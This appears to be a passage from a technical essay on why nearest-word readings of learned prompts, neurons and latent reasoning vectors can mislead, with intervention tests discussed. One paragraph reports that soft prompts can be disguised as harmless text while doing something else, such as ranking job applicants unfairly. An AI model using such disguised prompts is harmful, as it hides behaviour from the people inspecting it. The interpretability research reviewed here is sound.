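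For example, suppose the embedding of "dog" is (10, 0, 0) and that of "tax" is (0, 10, 0). The model rates a review as positive when the prompt's third coordinate is above zero and as negative when it is below. The prompts (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) then have opposite effects, but "dog" is the nearest word to both, with a cosine of 0.995. The penalty for each prompt's distance from "dog" is only 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. Khashabi and colleagues prove that infinitely many prompts share the same nearest words under any ordinary distance measure. The proof does not guarantee that any of those prompts does a given task well, but the experiments provide evidence that some do.

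The method worked less well with texts of four tokens, where the overlap stayed below 60%, probably because such short prompts have little room to encode a task. In longer prompts, the few words that changed could hint at the task, as when "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep" in a prompt for rating films. But exact copies of the texts worked nearly as well, and on the two-rating film task the drop in performance shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could use this to hide a harmful prompt, such as one that ranks job applicants unfairly, behind a harmless description.

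### When the nearest word is only the starting point

A prompt's nearest words can be uninformative even when no one has tied the prompt to a text. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts of 256 vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that had been further trained with reinforcement learning. They examined prompts for six models, and in each, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as their nearest word.

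In five of the models the vectors had nevertheless moved far from the starting token, with a median cosine to it of only 0.25 to 0.34. If the change is at right angles to the original embedding, a cosine of 0.3 means the change is about 3.2 times as long as the embedding. The starting token can remain nearest because the change points in a direction where there are no words. In the sixth model, GPT-OSS, the cosine was 0.999, so the vectors hardly turned, although their lengths may have changed.

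Other prompts have nearest words that seem unrelated to the task and to each other. The project page *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes a prompt that makes a model answer concisely. The prompt's nearest words include "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals" and a Korean word for "became", all with cosines of around 0.09. The prompt's vectors are therefore almost at right angles (about 85 degrees) to even their closest words. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) calls the results of such searches "inscrutable gibberish".

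In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) dispute the idea that learned prompts behave like words. They found that the prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and they argue that direct comparisons may therefore mislead. Such comparisons can mislead even if Lester and colleagues' clusters are real, because a search always returns the nearest words, however far away they are. Anyone interpreting a learned prompt should therefore report the cosines and the words from which the prompt was initialised.

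### One direction, several apparent meanings

The choice of reference pool can also make a vector seem to have a meaning it does not have. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single coordinates, or neurons, of BERT's final hidden states. For each sentence, they took the state at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They then collected the ten sentences with the highest value on a given neuron. They did this separately for four text collections, which had about 625,000 sentences in total.

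The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed between collections. Those from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about what songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections could have given the neuron a clear but wrong label.

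Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random selections. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Since they found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, finding a pattern is poor evidence that the model uses that particular direction to encode a concept.

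Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences cluster. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and sentences close together within a region tend to share a topic. Suppose questions about songs score 3 on some coordinate and other questions score 1, while sentences about battles score 3 and other encyclopaedia sentences score 1. A high score then corresponds to songs in one collection and battles in the other, although the coordinate alone is not enough to identify either topic. Consistent with this, the top sentences for neurons with an apparent meaning were closer to being one another's nearest neighbours than the top sentences for neurons without one.

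Some directions had a consistent relation to words. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23–30% of word-neuron pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

A neighbour list needs the same kind of check, because its words depend on which texts are searched. It is safer to search several collections separately and see which parts of the interpretation recur than to pool them all, because the collection closest to the hidden state could fill the list.

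### Features that take up little distance

Even with a good pool, a vector's nearest neighbours mainly reflect whichever features contribute most to the distance between vectors. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several independent features of the same input, each with its own output. In the simplest experiment, the input was 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The trained network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

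The researchers measured how much of the variance in the hidden states each feature explained. With $h$ as a hidden state after subtracting the average and $\hat h_f$ as the best linear prediction of it from feature $f$ alone, the share is roughly

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h_f\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one about 5%.

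Distances between inputs can be calculated from these shares. Suppose the total variance is 1, with 0.5 from the easy feature and 0.05 from the hard one. If the two features lie at right angles and everything else varies independently, pairs of inputs have the following average squared distances.

| Features on which the two inputs differ | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 |
| Hard feature only | 1.1 |
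| Easy feature only | 2.9 |
| Both | 3.1 |

A neighbour list from this network would probably reflect the easy feature clearly and the hard one only faintly, although the output depends equally on both. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance doesn't solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues compared whole networks by the distances among their hidden states and found that networks computing different features could look more alike than networks computing the same ones. The two measures gave similar results.

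Learning order explains part of the imbalance, because training the network on the hard feature first reduced it but did not eliminate it. The researchers also point out that a network can compute a complex feature in more ways, which can spread the feature's variance over several patterns. Features present in 10% of inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, partly because a yes-or-no feature with frequency $q$ has variance $q(1-q)$, which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%.

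The bias is common but has exceptions. It appeared in transformers, where features that the model had to output earlier also tended to explain more variance. But in one experiment with residual image networks, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that the simplest feature always explains the most variance.

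### Testing a reading by changing the vector

Natural hidden states are not optimised to mislead, so Khashabi and colleagues' prompts may be weak evidence of how often ordinary neighbour lists are wrong. Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 paper gives another reason for some optimism, which is that limits on computation may push networks towards simpler formats. Homomorphic encryption shows that a useful computation can have unreadable internal states, since it works on encrypted data, but it is too slow for many practical purposes. However, Zhang and colleagues' prompts and the networks with easy and hard features also came from training that was not meant to mislead.

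Researchers can test whether a vector's nearest word matches its function by changing the vector and observing the output. Suppose a model is working out 3 × 4 + 5 and the nearest word to one of its internal vectors is "12". If the model uses that vector as the intermediate result, replacing it with a vector for "20" should change the answer from 17 to 25. If the answer stays at 17, the model probably gets the intermediate result from somewhere else.

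This kind of test succeeded in the network with an easy and a hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the typical hidden states with and without a feature and added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the network's answers about that feature for every input and did not affect its answers about the other feature unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature, which neighbours are likely to miss, needed a smaller change. In the example with total variance 1, its two values are 0.45 apart, compared with 1.41 for the easy feature.

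Zhang and colleagues came close to testing nearest words directly in GPT-OSS. They compared the next-token predictions of the original model with those of the version trained by reinforcement learning, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The learned prompt reduced the divergence from 0.225 to 0.030. The table gives the share of this gap that each addition closed.

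| Added to the original model's input | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 86.8% |
| The same prompt before training | 2% |
| Instruction to check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction to verify the work | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction to read carefully and answer | 1.1% |

For most of the trained vectors, the nearest word was still the token the vector started from. Replacing each vector with its nearest word would therefore largely restore the untrained prompt, which had almost no effect, so the nearest words do not explain what the trained prompt does.

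The instructions test a different reading of the prompt, based on its effect on the output. The prompt made the model more likely to write "But" and "Check" and less likely to write "So" and "Thus", as if the model were questioning its results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prompt did not learn "a message that can be put into words". This goes further than their evidence, because they tried only three instructions on one prompt. A longer text or worked examples might work better.

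### Reasoning steps kept as vectors

Some recent models do part of their reasoning without writing it out. During that part, they feed the last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word at each step. The words nearest to these vectors may not match the vectors' function, even if they read like the missing text.

Several studies have tested whether such vectors work as reasoning steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) perturbs the vectors of a model called COCONUT and swaps them between inputs. If the vectors encode meaningful steps, either change should alter the predictions. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changes one step at a time and measures the effect on the answer that can be decoded at later steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to testing a neighbour reading. It first compares the vectors with those of written-out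 reasoning, then checks whether manipulating them changes the output predictably.

*CALR* (2026) shows why the choice of intervention matters. One model it tests, RoT, had an accuracy of 43%. Deleting the reasoning vectors, or replacing them with random ones of the same length, reduced this to 1%. Accuracy was 42% with vectors from a different problem and 43% with the same constant vector for every problem. The model therefore needed suitable vectors in those positions, but not their information about the problem. The deletion and random-replacement tests alone would have suggested that the model relied on the reasoning in the vectors.

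Models that reason about images gave similar results. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that giving the model Monet the same vector at every step and for every input hardly changed its performance. Replacing the vectors with pure noise made little difference in another model, Mirage. Performance fell sharply only when the researchers set the vectors close to zero in one version, which made the model repeat itself. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models, including Monet, and for each found at least one uninformative replacement that kept accuracy about the same.

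These experiments limit what the vectors' nearest words could explain, although they did not start from those words. If vectors from another problem work equally well, even an accurate list of words for the original vectors would not describe information that the answer depends on. The result may differ for models that depend more on their reasoning vectors. For image patches, the edits by Feucht and colleagues did change what models wrote, but the LatentLens readings have not yet had a comparable test.

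Interventions also have weaknesses. A model may normally use a vector but answer from the question instead when the vector is replaced, so an unchanged answer shows only that the vector was not necessary. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong change to one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause. Researchers also usually choose to change features that an earlier analysis has found. In the network with two features, they would find the easy one in a neighbour list and confirm it with an intervention, but neither step would lead them to look for the hard one.
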